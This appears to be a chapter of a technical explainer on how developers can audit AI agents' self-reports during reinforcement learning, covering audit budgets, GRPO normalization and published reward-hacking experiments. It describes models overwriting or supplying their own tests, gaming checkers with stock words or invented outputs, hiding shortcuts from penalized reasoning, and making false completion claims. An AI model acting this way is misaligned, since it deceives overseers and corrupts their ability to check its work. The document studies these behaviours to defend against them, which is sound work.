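So far, this section has assumed that a developer can choose any audit rate. In practice, the number of audits may be fixed, so the rate falls as more agents claim to have finished the task. Suppose deterring lies requires auditing 10% of claims, and 2,000 of 10,000 rollouts finish the task. If only those 2,000 claim completion, 500 audits cover 25% of the claims, and an agent that lies can expect a lower reward than if it told the truth. If all 10,000 claim completion, the same 500 audits cover 5%, and every agent that didn't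 finish can expect a higher reward from lying.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, each agent reports a type, and higher types receive larger payments. The critical budget is the number of agents multiplied by the audit rate needed to stop the second-highest type from claiming to be the highest, which is 1,000 audits here. At or below that budget, it is an equilibrium under every audit rule for all agents to claim the highest type, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own report. The developer therefore has to budget for every agent that could make a claim, not just those that normally do.

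With a larger budget, a rule that responds to the reports can prevent this outcome by moving all the audits to the highest claim if too many agents make it. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best rule, assuming that penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments. The best rule may still allow some false claims when stopping them would take too many audits. Das and colleagues also show that larger penalties can replace some audits. If *g* + *f* doubles, half the audit rate gives the same incentives.

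These proofs assume that audits never make mistakes, and the researchers leave noisy audits as an open problem. They also assume that each agent decides separately. But training rollouts come from the same model, so if it learns to claim completion whether or not it has finished the task, these claims can increase across all rollouts at once. Auditing a fixed percentage of claims keeps each claim's chance of being audited from falling, but the number of audits then grows with the number of claims.

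### What a model in training experiences

All of this theory assumes that the agent knows the audit rate and weighs the expected penalty. A taxpayer who has never been audited can still fear an audit, but training changes a model only through the rewards of rollouts that took place, so a penalty that no rollout received has no effect.

At the minimum audit rate, lying gains nothing on average, whatever the penalty. But a larger penalty spreads the individual rewards more widely around that average. Their standard deviation is the square root of *g* × *f*.

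| Penalty | Required audit rate | Chance that 100 false claims all escape | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 50% | Practically zero | *g* |
| 9*g* | 10% | 0.003% | 3*g* |
| 99*g* | 1% | 37% | 10*g* |
| 999*g* | 0.1% | 90% | 32*g* |

With the largest penalty, a model could tell 100 lies and most likely be rewarded for all of them. One rare penalty would have to outweigh all those rewards, and a training setup that limits the size of rewards would shrink that penalty. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off in simulated audits of groups of six agents, where payments were scaled up to compensate for rare audits. Lower audit rates made the payments more variable and left more rounds without any audit. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of being audited, 74% of rounds have no audit.

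Penalties also become rarer as training succeeds. If 1% of rollouts still contain a false claim and the developer audits 10% of rollouts, one rollout in 1,000 receives a penalty. By the formula for intermittent bugs, the developer needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one penalty. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same calculation to work out how many random audits would expose a dishonest AI service.

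Over enough rollouts, the average reward favors honesty when the audit rate is above the minimum, but training may still fail to produce honest agents. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) trained small networks in a game where any agent could stop an unsafe task by reporting it, but the whole team then lost its reward. Agents caught staying silent in an audit were fined heavily enough to make reporting by everyone the best policy. When the agents shared one network that had already learned silence, and each decided independently whether to report, they failed in all 48 runs to learn to report unsafe tasks reliably while letting safe ones finish. With the same audit budget, they learned to do so in all 48 runs when a single random draw decided for all of them at once.

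When only one agent reports, the team loses its reward and the other agents still risk fines, so a small step toward reporting seems to make things worse even though the team would do better if every agent switched completely. Reports were also rare at the start of training. A typical batch of training data had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, and a batch without one gave the network no example of what reporting earned.

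## Sampled checks inside reinforcement learning

A common kind of training algorithm compares each rollout with other rollouts of the same task, so the same penalty can have a large effect in one set of rollouts and none in another.

### How a rollout's siblings change its reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the AI company DeepSeek. The model attempts each task several times, and these attempts form a group. For each rollout in the group, the algorithm calculates an advantage:

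advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that comparing rollouts with each other removes the need to train a critic, a separate model that predicts rewards.

Suppose the maintenance agent attempts its task eight times. Each attempt, or rollout, earns a reward of 1 if the agent claims that all tests pass and a quick check accepts the claim, and 0 if the agent admits that some fail.

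| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Push on each pass | Push on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A pass always earns a reward of 1, but its advantage ranges from 2.47 to 0, depending on the other rollouts in its group. A false claim of success is reinforced most when the other seven rollouts admit failure, and those seven honest rollouts become slightly less likely. If all eight rollouts claim success, the model learns nothing from the group, even if every claim is false.

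Dividing by the standard deviation, called normalization, gives extra weight to tasks that nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some developers skip this step and use only the distance from the group mean. This choice greatly affects some kinds of audit.

### What a cheap check's record cannot reveal

A developer might hope to find false passes without any audits, by studying the data that training already produces. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method can guarantee this. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.)

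Their proof compares two worlds with the same model, tasks and check. In one, every answer the check accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are wrong, and the researchers call these hacks. Training uses only the check's verdicts, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds. Any alarm based on those records will therefore go off as often when there are no hacks as when there are many.

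A developer who knows that some accepted answers are hacks still can't tell from these records which ones they are. For any accepted answer, the records fit both a world where it is correct and a world where it is a hack, so any method of labelling it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two. No adjustment based only on these records can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers, because the records would look the same if the correct answers and hacks were swapped. In that case, the adjustment would do the opposite of what the developer wanted.

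The theorem covers guarantees that hold whatever "correct" means for the task, so monitors can still be useful. The Qwen team's monitor, which reduced rewards for known tricks, relied on people's knowledge that copying a published fix is not a repair. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the check's verdicts.

Moya and colleagues also derive when hacks take over. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions of change in the model that most increase the (log) probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. In their idealized version of training, the hacked share grows exactly when

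(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

The product is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also teaches the model to prefer hacks over correct ones. The term with *q* is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can lead to more hacking. In a simple simulation, correctness kept rising when hacks started at 10% of accepted answers. When hacks started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell throughout. The reward rose in all three cases. These results are a reason to start auditing early.

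One proposed remedy is called projected audit correction. Audits reveal which accepted answers are hacks. The method finds the change to the model that would most reduce the audited hacks, then removes any part of that change that would affect the growth rate of accepted answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. For this to reduce hacking, the audited hacks must be representative, and the correction must outweigh how strongly the check that accepts them reinforces hacks.

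To test it, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The simple check looked at only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Auditing a quarter may have been enough because the experiment was designed around a single kind of hack, so the model could learn what to avoid from almost any sample of audits.

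### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

A reward favors true claims only if the check's false-pass and false-alarm rates add up to less than 1 throughout training. A model can change both rates by changing what it writes.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers. They introduced different mistakes into an otherwise perfect check and measured how many answers were really correct.

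| Planted mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Improvement stops too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

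The model earned the "Certainly" reward by putting that word in front of mostly sound reasoning. Once almost every rollout contained the word, almost every rollout passed, and the model learned nothing more from groups with identical rewards. The model earned the "python" reward by writing something that looked like code and inventing the output, and this replaced the arithmetic. So the damage depends partly on whether the rewarded habit tends to come with right or wrong answers. It also depends on how common the habit is at the start, because rare habits that came with wrong answers mostly disappeared.

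Even extreme false alarms did less harm. When the check rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other filled its answers with repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognized them as English. Both then learned the arithmetic.

A developer cannot reliably rank checks by their error rates before training. In one experiment, a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the model trained with it ended up less accurate.

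The researchers also tried using the perfect check for all rollouts in some training steps and the faulty one in the rest. In the runs where improvement had stopped early, using the perfect check in every tenth step recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the run that had collapsed, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect check in every second step. Using the perfect check in 10% of steps may therefore be plenty or far too little, depending on a mistake in the faulty check that the developer doesn't know about.

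Even when accuracy recovered, the models usually kept the habit. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the faulty check then passed everything. An agent might similarly learn to include a stock phrase about careful verification in its reports, whether or not it verified anything. The experiment used small models with planted mistakes on a simple task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

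### Which rollouts to audit, and what a caught one should earn

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to allocate a limited number of audits in GRPO. They used two environments in which a model can pass a quick check without solving the task.

In the LeetCode environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Qwen3-4B writes solutions to programming problems. One check runs a function that tests the solution, but the model can supply its own version of that function. The other check, which takes more resources, runs the problem's real tests.

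*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents the other environment. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it submits a solution file and a test file. The check that takes less work runs the test file. A model can pass it by changing the target in the solution file or by making the test always succeed. The check that takes more work compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

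Khalifa and colleagues found that such habits can come from data collected before reinforcement learning begins. When they started reinforcement learning directly, using the weak check, only two of eight models learned to hack. They then collected solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the weak check, and trained models on these before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks, which the filter could not remove because every hack passes the weak check. Several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-7B, which hacked in 96% of its final attempts.

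Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B for Countdown-Code. In both environments, they started from partly trained models that hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts, then trained them for 40 more steps. They set the audit budget as a share of the rollouts that passed the initial check.

The reward for a caught hack turned out to be crucial. Suppose two of the maintenance agent's eight rollouts pass with false claims and the other six admit failure. If audits catch both false claims and give them 0, the same as an honest failure, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns neither to make false claims nor to avoid them. If caught claims get −1 instead, the group mean is −0.25, compared with 0.25 without audits. Each false claim is then 0.75 below the mean instead of 0.75 above it, and each honest failure is 0.25 above it.

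Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, a caught hack earns 2*b* − *a*. (Here *a* is a reward, not a false-alarm rate.) In LeetCode a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack earned −2.5. In Countdown-Code the three rewards were 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8.

In LeetCode, when the costly check examined every pass but caught hacks earned only the failure reward, between 1% and 21% of rollouts in the last ten steps were still hacks. With the reflected penalty, none were. This fits the earlier formula, in which auditing every claim only brings the expected gain from lying down to zero if there is no penalty for being caught. Hacks also persisted because some rollouts replaced the tests but solved the problem correctly too, so they kept their full reward, which reinforced replacing the tests.

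Li and colleagues also tested which passes to audit. Their rule audits every pass in the group with the fewest passes, then moves to the group with the next fewest, until the budget runs out. Training reinforces a hack most strongly when few others in its group pass, so catching it changes the update the most. Passes in these groups were also more likely to be hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of these audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers chose groups at random.

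The table shows the LeetCode results with the reflected penalty and a budget of 33% of passes. Each audit rule had three runs, and the version without audits had one.

| Passes audited | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits used per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

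When audits began with the groups that had the fewest passes, hacking disappeared within about ten steps. This rule also used about half as many audits as the random rules, because the number of passes fell as the hacks disappeared. It audited only about 13% of the 10,240 rollouts in each run.

When audits took groups in random order, 84% to 95% of late rollouts still supplied their own tests, including most rollouts with correct solutions. The share was below 0.4% when audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes.

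In Countdown-Code, a single run with randomly ordered groups ended with a hack rate of 50%, compared with 0.08% under the new rule. Accuracy on unseen problems was also 5.3 points higher under the new rule. In LeetCode, the two rules led to about the same accuracy on unseen problems, although the randomly audited models hacked in about half or more of their attempts.

Here, the original version of Moya and colleagues' correction ruined the model within one step, and hacking rose to 65% with an adapted version. Li and colleagues explain that the method leaves the cheap check's reward in place, so every step still reinforces hacks. The 65% result comes from one run of an adaptation that lacks the original's guarantees, so it is weak evidence against the idea in general.

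### How small the budget can be

With an audit budget of 20% of passes, the new rule still removed hacking from LeetCode in both runs. With 10%, hacks remained in 40% and 45% of late rollouts, because the rule audited too few groups to offset the hacks reinforced in the rest.

A larger penalty helped only for a while. With a 10% budget and −11.5 for a caught hack, hacking dropped to 2% about halfway through the run, then climbed to 10% by the end. When training continued, hacking reached 45% within ten steps. Tripling the change that each audit made to the group's advantages worked better and reduced hacking to 0.04%, though only in one run.

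The results also depend on when auditing starts. The successful runs with a 20% budget began auditing after 80 steps of training. When Li and colleagues started after 120 steps, the same budget left hacks in 31% of late rollouts. By then, hacking may have spread further, into groups where most rollouts pass. The rule reaches those groups last, and a hack gets no push in a group where every rollout passes. The rule therefore depends on stopping hacks before they become common.

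Another rule tested in Countdown-Code chose audits using advance knowledge of which passes were hacks and which audits would change the update most. It matched the main rule's results with 648 audits instead of 1,403. No developer has that knowledge, but a predictor of suspicious passes that takes little compute might avoid some of the extra audits.

### Corrections that are right only on average

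Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard way to make a random sample stand in for a complete check. It enlarges each penalty to make up for the hacks that the audits miss. If the developer audits each pass with probability *p*, and a caught hack would earn *c* in a complete check, then a hack caught in the sample earns

*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*

With Countdown-Code's rewards and a 28% audit rate, this is 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. The average reward for a hack is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as if the developer had audited every pass.

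Normalization breaks this. Suppose a group contains four hacks and four failures, and the audits catch one hack:

| Rollout | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The caught hack | −5.94 | −2.42 |
| Each of the three other hacks | 1.2 | +0.59 |
| Each of the four failures | 0.2 | +0.17 |

The large penalty lowers the group mean, so the other three hacks score well relative to it. It also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty's own effect. In a group of *K* rollouts, no penalty can push a rollout down by more than (*K* − 1)/√*K*, which is 2.47 for eight rollouts and 3.75 for sixteen. Averaged over the number of hacks the audits might catch, each hack in this example gets a push of about +0.03, compared with −0.94 under a complete check.

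Without normalization, the weighting brought hacking below 1% in all three Countdown-Code runs. In a run with normalization, hacking stayed at 19%.

Models trained with the working version were still 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first. Li and colleagues also tested a correction proposed by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, which works with normalization. It calculates a group's advantages with and without the audit and divides the difference by the probability of auditing the group. On average, this gives the same update as auditing everything. The correction reduced hacking to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but accuracy on new problems was also 8 to 11.5 points lower.

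The likely cause is noise. The correction's average update is a good one, since a complete check led to accuracy within about two points of the fewest-passes rule, but individual updates can be far from that average. In the only run that gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit, the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy. The fewest-passes rule is biased because it leaves out groups with many passes, but its updates are steadier. In LeetCode the group correction showed no detectable loss, but this is weak evidence because accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

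### Comparison with the simple audit threshold

The break-even audit rate, from the earlier formula, is *g*/(*g* + *f*). In LeetCode, the reward for an undetected hack was 3 higher than for a failure (*g* = 3.5 − 0.5), and the reward for a caught hack was 3 lower (*f* = 0.5 − (−2.5)). The reflected penalty always makes *f* equal to *g*, so random audits need a rate of 50%. At 33%, the average reward for a hack was still 1.52, compared with 0.5 for a failure. As the formula predicts, random audits failed at that rate in LeetCode and at 28% in Countdown-Code.

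Li and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is only a rough calculation. It treats each rollout as a separate choice between lying and admitting failure, and ignores sibling rollouts, normalization, and the habits that correct and false answers share. The fewest-passes rule succeeded with budgets well below 50% because it audited every pass in some groups and none in others, instead of spreading its audits evenly.

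The formula also failed a more demanding test. With a penalty of −11.5, *f* is 12 and the required audit rate is 20%. Li and colleagues audited whole groups at random at twice that rate, 40%, and hacking persisted in both runs. When they audited single passes at 40%, the audits suppressed hacking in one run, but the other ended with a hacking rate of about 14%.

Normalization may explain why the heavier penalty achieved so little. In a group of 16 with one hack and 15 failures, the hack gets +3.75 after normalization if it escapes and −3.75 if an audit catches it. Any penalty that puts the hack's reward below a failure's gives the same −3.75, so the break-even audit rate is 50% for all such penalties. Consistent with this, a penalty of only −0.25 also removed hacking in a run that audited the groups with the fewest passes first.

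Adding up the advantages that hacks would receive under a given audit plan predicted whether hacking would persist better than the formula did. The calculation used about 1,000 tasks and the model from before the training run. A negative total predicted that training would suppress hacking, and a positive total predicted that hacking would persist. The prediction was correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers recorded it beforehand. A developer could use the total to reject an audit plan that is likely to fail before paying for the training run, though calculating it requires costly checks on the sample. The total cannot rank the promising plans, since a rule designed to make it more negative suppressed hacking less well in training.

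These experiments are a favorable case for sampling. The costly check was actually cheap to run, so the researchers could label every rollout and measure the results. They also assumed that it made no mistakes. If a costly check consistently missed certain hacks, it would reward them, and training would push the model toward them. The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and hacking might return in runs longer than 40 steps.

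The audits also examined solutions to tasks, not claims in reports. By the same reasoning, if two of 16 agents in a group report success, it may make sense to audit those two first. But a report contains many claims, and the rollout gets only one reward.

Training on long agent tasks may not use group comparisons. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the AI company Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched for GLM-5.2. Z.ai explains, in a passage quoted in *GRPO without the maths* (2026), that its system splits very long rollouts into pieces, and that attempts at the same task produce different numbers of pieces with very different lengths. The company now uses a critic to judge each rollout individually. With a critic, an unexpected pass is reinforced most strongly, so a comparable rule would first audit the passes that the critic predicted were unlikely. Li and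 colleagues did not test this rule.

### Budgeted second checks with a certificate

A developer can also leave doubtful verdicts out of training. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each verdict of a lightweight check a confidence score. If the score is high, training uses the verdict. If it is in a middle range, the system asks a second checker and uses the verdict only if that checker agrees with enough confidence. Otherwise, or if the budget for second checks has run out, the rollout does not affect the model.

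The score limits come with a statistical certificate. The researchers choose several candidate rules and run each one on a separate set of examples. Only after recording every decision do they look up the correct answers. Let *u* be 1 if a rule uses a verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be 1 if it uses a verdict that is wrong. To certify that at most a share *ρ* of the used verdicts are wrong, with *M* candidate rules, *n* examples and a probability *δ* of error, they require

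average of (*w* − *ρu*) + √(ln(3*M*/*δ*) / 2*n*) ≤ 0

The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Among the rules that meet this condition and stay within budget, the system picks the one that can be shown to use the most verdicts. If no rule qualifies, training uses none.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and a limit of 8% wrong verdicts.

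| Method | Verdicts used | Wrong among those used | Final accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every verdict | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 1.00 |
| Ask the second checker every time | 74% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 1.38 |
| Certified rule | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% | 1.16 |

The certified rule asked the second checker about only 18% of verdicts. It is only slightly more accurate than asking every time, so its main advantage is making fewer calls to the second checker. The rule also only leaves out doubtful verdicts, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the reward from caught hacks was often not enough, and the model had to be pushed away from them.

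Certifying a rule can take many examples with known correct answers. The rule in the table used 41.25% of all verdicts, and the wrong verdicts it used made up 2.88% of all verdicts, so the average in the formula is 0.0288 − 0.08 × 0.4125 = −0.0042. With 20 candidate rules and 95% confidence, the safety margin shrinks to 0.0042 only after about 200,000 examples. An answer key can supply that many correct answers for school mathematics. If each example needed a four-hour load test, the full set would take 800,000 machine-hours. A rule with an error rate further below the limit would need far fewer examples.

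The certificate covers the verdicts used in one stage of training, not the behavior of the finished model. It is no longer valid when the model, the check or the kind of task changes. When the researchers moved to another set of mathematics problems and kept the old certificate, 10.7% of the verdicts they used were wrong, above the 8% limit. Recalibrating on the new problems lowered this to 7.4%.

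## Which claims to check always, sample or leave unrewarded

Li and colleagues had one kind of result to audit and one costly check. The maintenance agent's report contains eight claims, and a single budget must cover their checks, which cost from a tenth of a cent to $1,000.

### Ranking the checks

A developer can rank checks by how much damage each one is likely to prevent per dollar:

score = *q* × *D* × *d* / *c*

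As in the price formula, *q* is the chance that the claim is false and *D* is the damage from a false pass. The check catches a false claim with probability *d*, and *c* is now the full price of running it once, including set-up, waiting and false alarms.

A check with a score below 1 costs more than the damage it prevents.

| Claim and check | Chance false | Damage | Chance caught | Price | Score |
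|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. No other service uses the old column: text search | 20% | $100 | 60% | $0.05 | 240 |
| 2. Changed only one file: comparison of files | 5% | $20 | 95% | $0.004 | 238 |
| 1. Ran the migration script: log lookup | 1% | $20 | 97% | $0.001 | 194 |
| 3. All tests pass: clean rerun | 10% | $20 | 95% | $0.50 | 3.8 |
| 5. Backup can be restored: restore test | 5% | $200 | 95% | $3.50 | 2.7 |
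| 4. Cause of the timeouts: repeated load tests | 40% | $50 | 90% | $12 | 1.5 |
| 7. Easy to maintain: an engineer's review | 30% | $10 | 80% | $30 | 0.08 |
| 6. No other service uses the old column: full search | 20% | $100 | 95% | $1,000 | 0.02 |

Most of the prices are the working times given earlier multiplied by an hourly rate of $3 for a server or $60 for an engineer. The price of the log lookup, the half hour for the engineer's review and everything in the other input columns are assumptions. The forecast about next week's load has no score, because no check can catch a false forecast before the reward has to be set in training.

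The claim about the old column appears twice in the ranking, near the top with a text search and at the bottom with a full search. The text search misses some uses that the full search would find, but it prevents far more damage per dollar. Because checks of the same claim can differ this much, it makes sense to rank checks rather than claims.

The value of *q*, the chance that a claim is false, should be the rate the developer would expect without the check. Rollouts from before the checks began can help to estimate it. The current rate would be too low, because few claims of a given type are false once a check works. If the share of false test claims fell from 10% to 1%, the score for rerunning the tests would drop from 3.8 to 0.38. A developer who followed the rule would then stop rerunning them, and the false claims could return.

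### A budget for 1,000 rollouts

Suppose the developer has $2,000 to check 1,000 rollouts of the maintenance task. Running the top four checks on every rollout costs $555. Spending the remaining $1,445 on restore tests would pay for about 410 of them and leave nothing for the other claims.

The developer doesn't need that many restores if the penalty for a caught false claim is large enough. Suppose an accepted claim scores 1, an honest admission 0 and a caught false claim −4. Lying then has no higher expected score than admitting once the developer audits 20% of claims, or about 21% if the restore test catches 95% of false claims. A rate of 25% leaves a small margin.

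| Claim | Check | Price | Audit rate | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ran the migration script | Log lookup | $0.001 | 100% | $1 | Reward or penalty every time |
| 2. Changed only one file | Comparison of files | $0.004 | 100% | $4 | Reward or penalty every time |
| 3. All tests pass | Clean rerun | $0.50 | 100% | $500 | Reward or penalty every time |
| 4. Cause of the timeouts | Repeated load tests | $12 | 3% | $360 | No reward; audits measure how often it is false |
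| 5. Backup can be restored | Restore test | $3.50 | 25% | $875 | Reward, with the heavy penalty if caught |
| 6. No other service uses the old column | Text search | $0.05 | 100% | $50 | Reward for the share of services searched; penalty if a use turns up |
| 7. Easy to maintain | Engineer's review | $30 | 0.5% | $150 | No reward |
| 8. Load will fall next week | Next week's figures | $0.001 | 100%, a week late | $1 | Score a stated probability later |

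This comes to $1,941, and the remaining $59 can pay for repeating unstable tests.

The claim about the timeouts gets no reward because the developer can't afford to deter false versions of it. Deterrence would require auditing at least 22% of these claims, which would cost about $2,670, more than the whole budget. At 3%, an agent would still gain on average by inventing a cause. The 30 audits are still useful for estimating how often the claim is false. If 12 of them find a false claim, the overall share of false claims is probably between 25% and 58%.

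Changing one number can move a claim to a different group. If the developer plants the fault, the load tests cost $12 in total. A model can then compare all 1,000 explanations with the known cause at an assumed 5 cents each, which brings the total cost to $62. Even if the model catches only 80% of false explanations, the score rises from 1.5 to about 258, and the claim moves from "no reward" to "check every time".

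The 25% audit rate depends on the −4 penalty. If a caught false claim earned −1 instead, deterring false claims about the backup would take an audit rate of 53%. That would cost about $1,840, but only $1,445 is left after the four checks that run every time, so the developer would have to restore a smaller database or stop rewarding the claim. The 25% rate also assumes that training does not normalize rewards within groups. If it does, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the heavier penalty would make very little difference, and that the developer should audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes.

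### Where false claims go when checks improve

The checks in the table also affect claims that nobody checks. Suppose an agent used to write "all tests pass" when tests were failing, and training now penalizes that. The agent could instead write "the fix is working as expected", which is a different type of claim and may not be checked, or "the test results look good", which is too vague for a program to contradict. It could also leave the tests out of its report. If these rollouts still earn reward for other reasons, training reinforces whichever option avoids the penalty.

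Employment contracts have a version of this problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

In a simple case, the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. Let *B*₁ be the value of a unit of effort on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of a unit on the unmeasured one, and *s* the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. An extra unit of measured effort then gains the employer *B*₁ and loses *s* × *B*₂, so the best payment per unit is

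*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

Suppose a unit of care over the claim about the tests is worth 1, and a unit over the diagnosis is worth 1.5. If *s* is 0.4, the best payment for the first is 0.4, less than half its worth. If *s* is 0.8, the same calculation gives −0.2, so the employer does better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the measured task.

But *s* can also be negative, which means that effort on one task makes effort on the other easier. If *s* is −0.4, the best payment is 1.6, more than the measured task is worth by itself. The formula therefore supports opposite policies, depending on whether honesty about checked claims displaces or encourages honesty about unchecked ones. The analogy is loose because a model does not ration effort as a worker does, though limits on rollout length have a similar effect.

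Direct measurements for agents' reports are scarce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that discussion of why training makes a trait more common relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and it proposes a framework for measuring the pressures involved. The closest evidence of displacement comes from an accident at Google.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

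Many models write out their reasoning before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

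During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates how much open discussion of shortcuts declined. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126, with about 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the 26% measures features associated with hacking, not confirmed hacks.

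Google compared this with a similar run that computed the penalty without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though this is one small run with one comparison. The penalty also applied to the model's reasoning rather than to a report to a user, but the same thing could happen to a report if a check penalizes what the agent admits and has no other evidence of what the agent did.

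### Evidence that honesty carries over

Other experiments suggest that *s* can be negative. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, where an answer key can show whether an admission is right. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, and those admissions are much harder to check.

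A model can admit something only if it has noticed it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated by satisfying a test that conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97%), the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning, and in about a third it called its own approach something like a hack. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models. Since the agents usually knew enough to report honestly, training could encourage them to do so.

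The largest attempt to use it is OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

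OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were unlike its training tasks and designed to induce misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, so if half of them broke the instructions, the model failed to confess to about 9% of those. Most of the failures to confess seem to have come from confusion rather than deception.

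Confession training can work with a judge that makes mistakes. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If false denials fool the judge half of the time, honesty still earns more reward as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions. This is the earlier condition that *a* + *f* must be less than 1. Honest confessions are also fairly easy to accept, because they identify the fault and the judge only has to confirm it.

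In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. The judge caught fewer and fewer of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all the failures.

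The main answers became less honest during the same training, so this result doesn't show that honesty spread to them. The false word counts stayed in the text the user would read. The confessions were honest about many kinds of misbehavior, so honesty carried over between topics, but only within the output that was rewarded for honesty. A developer can't assume that honest confessions will lead to honest reports.

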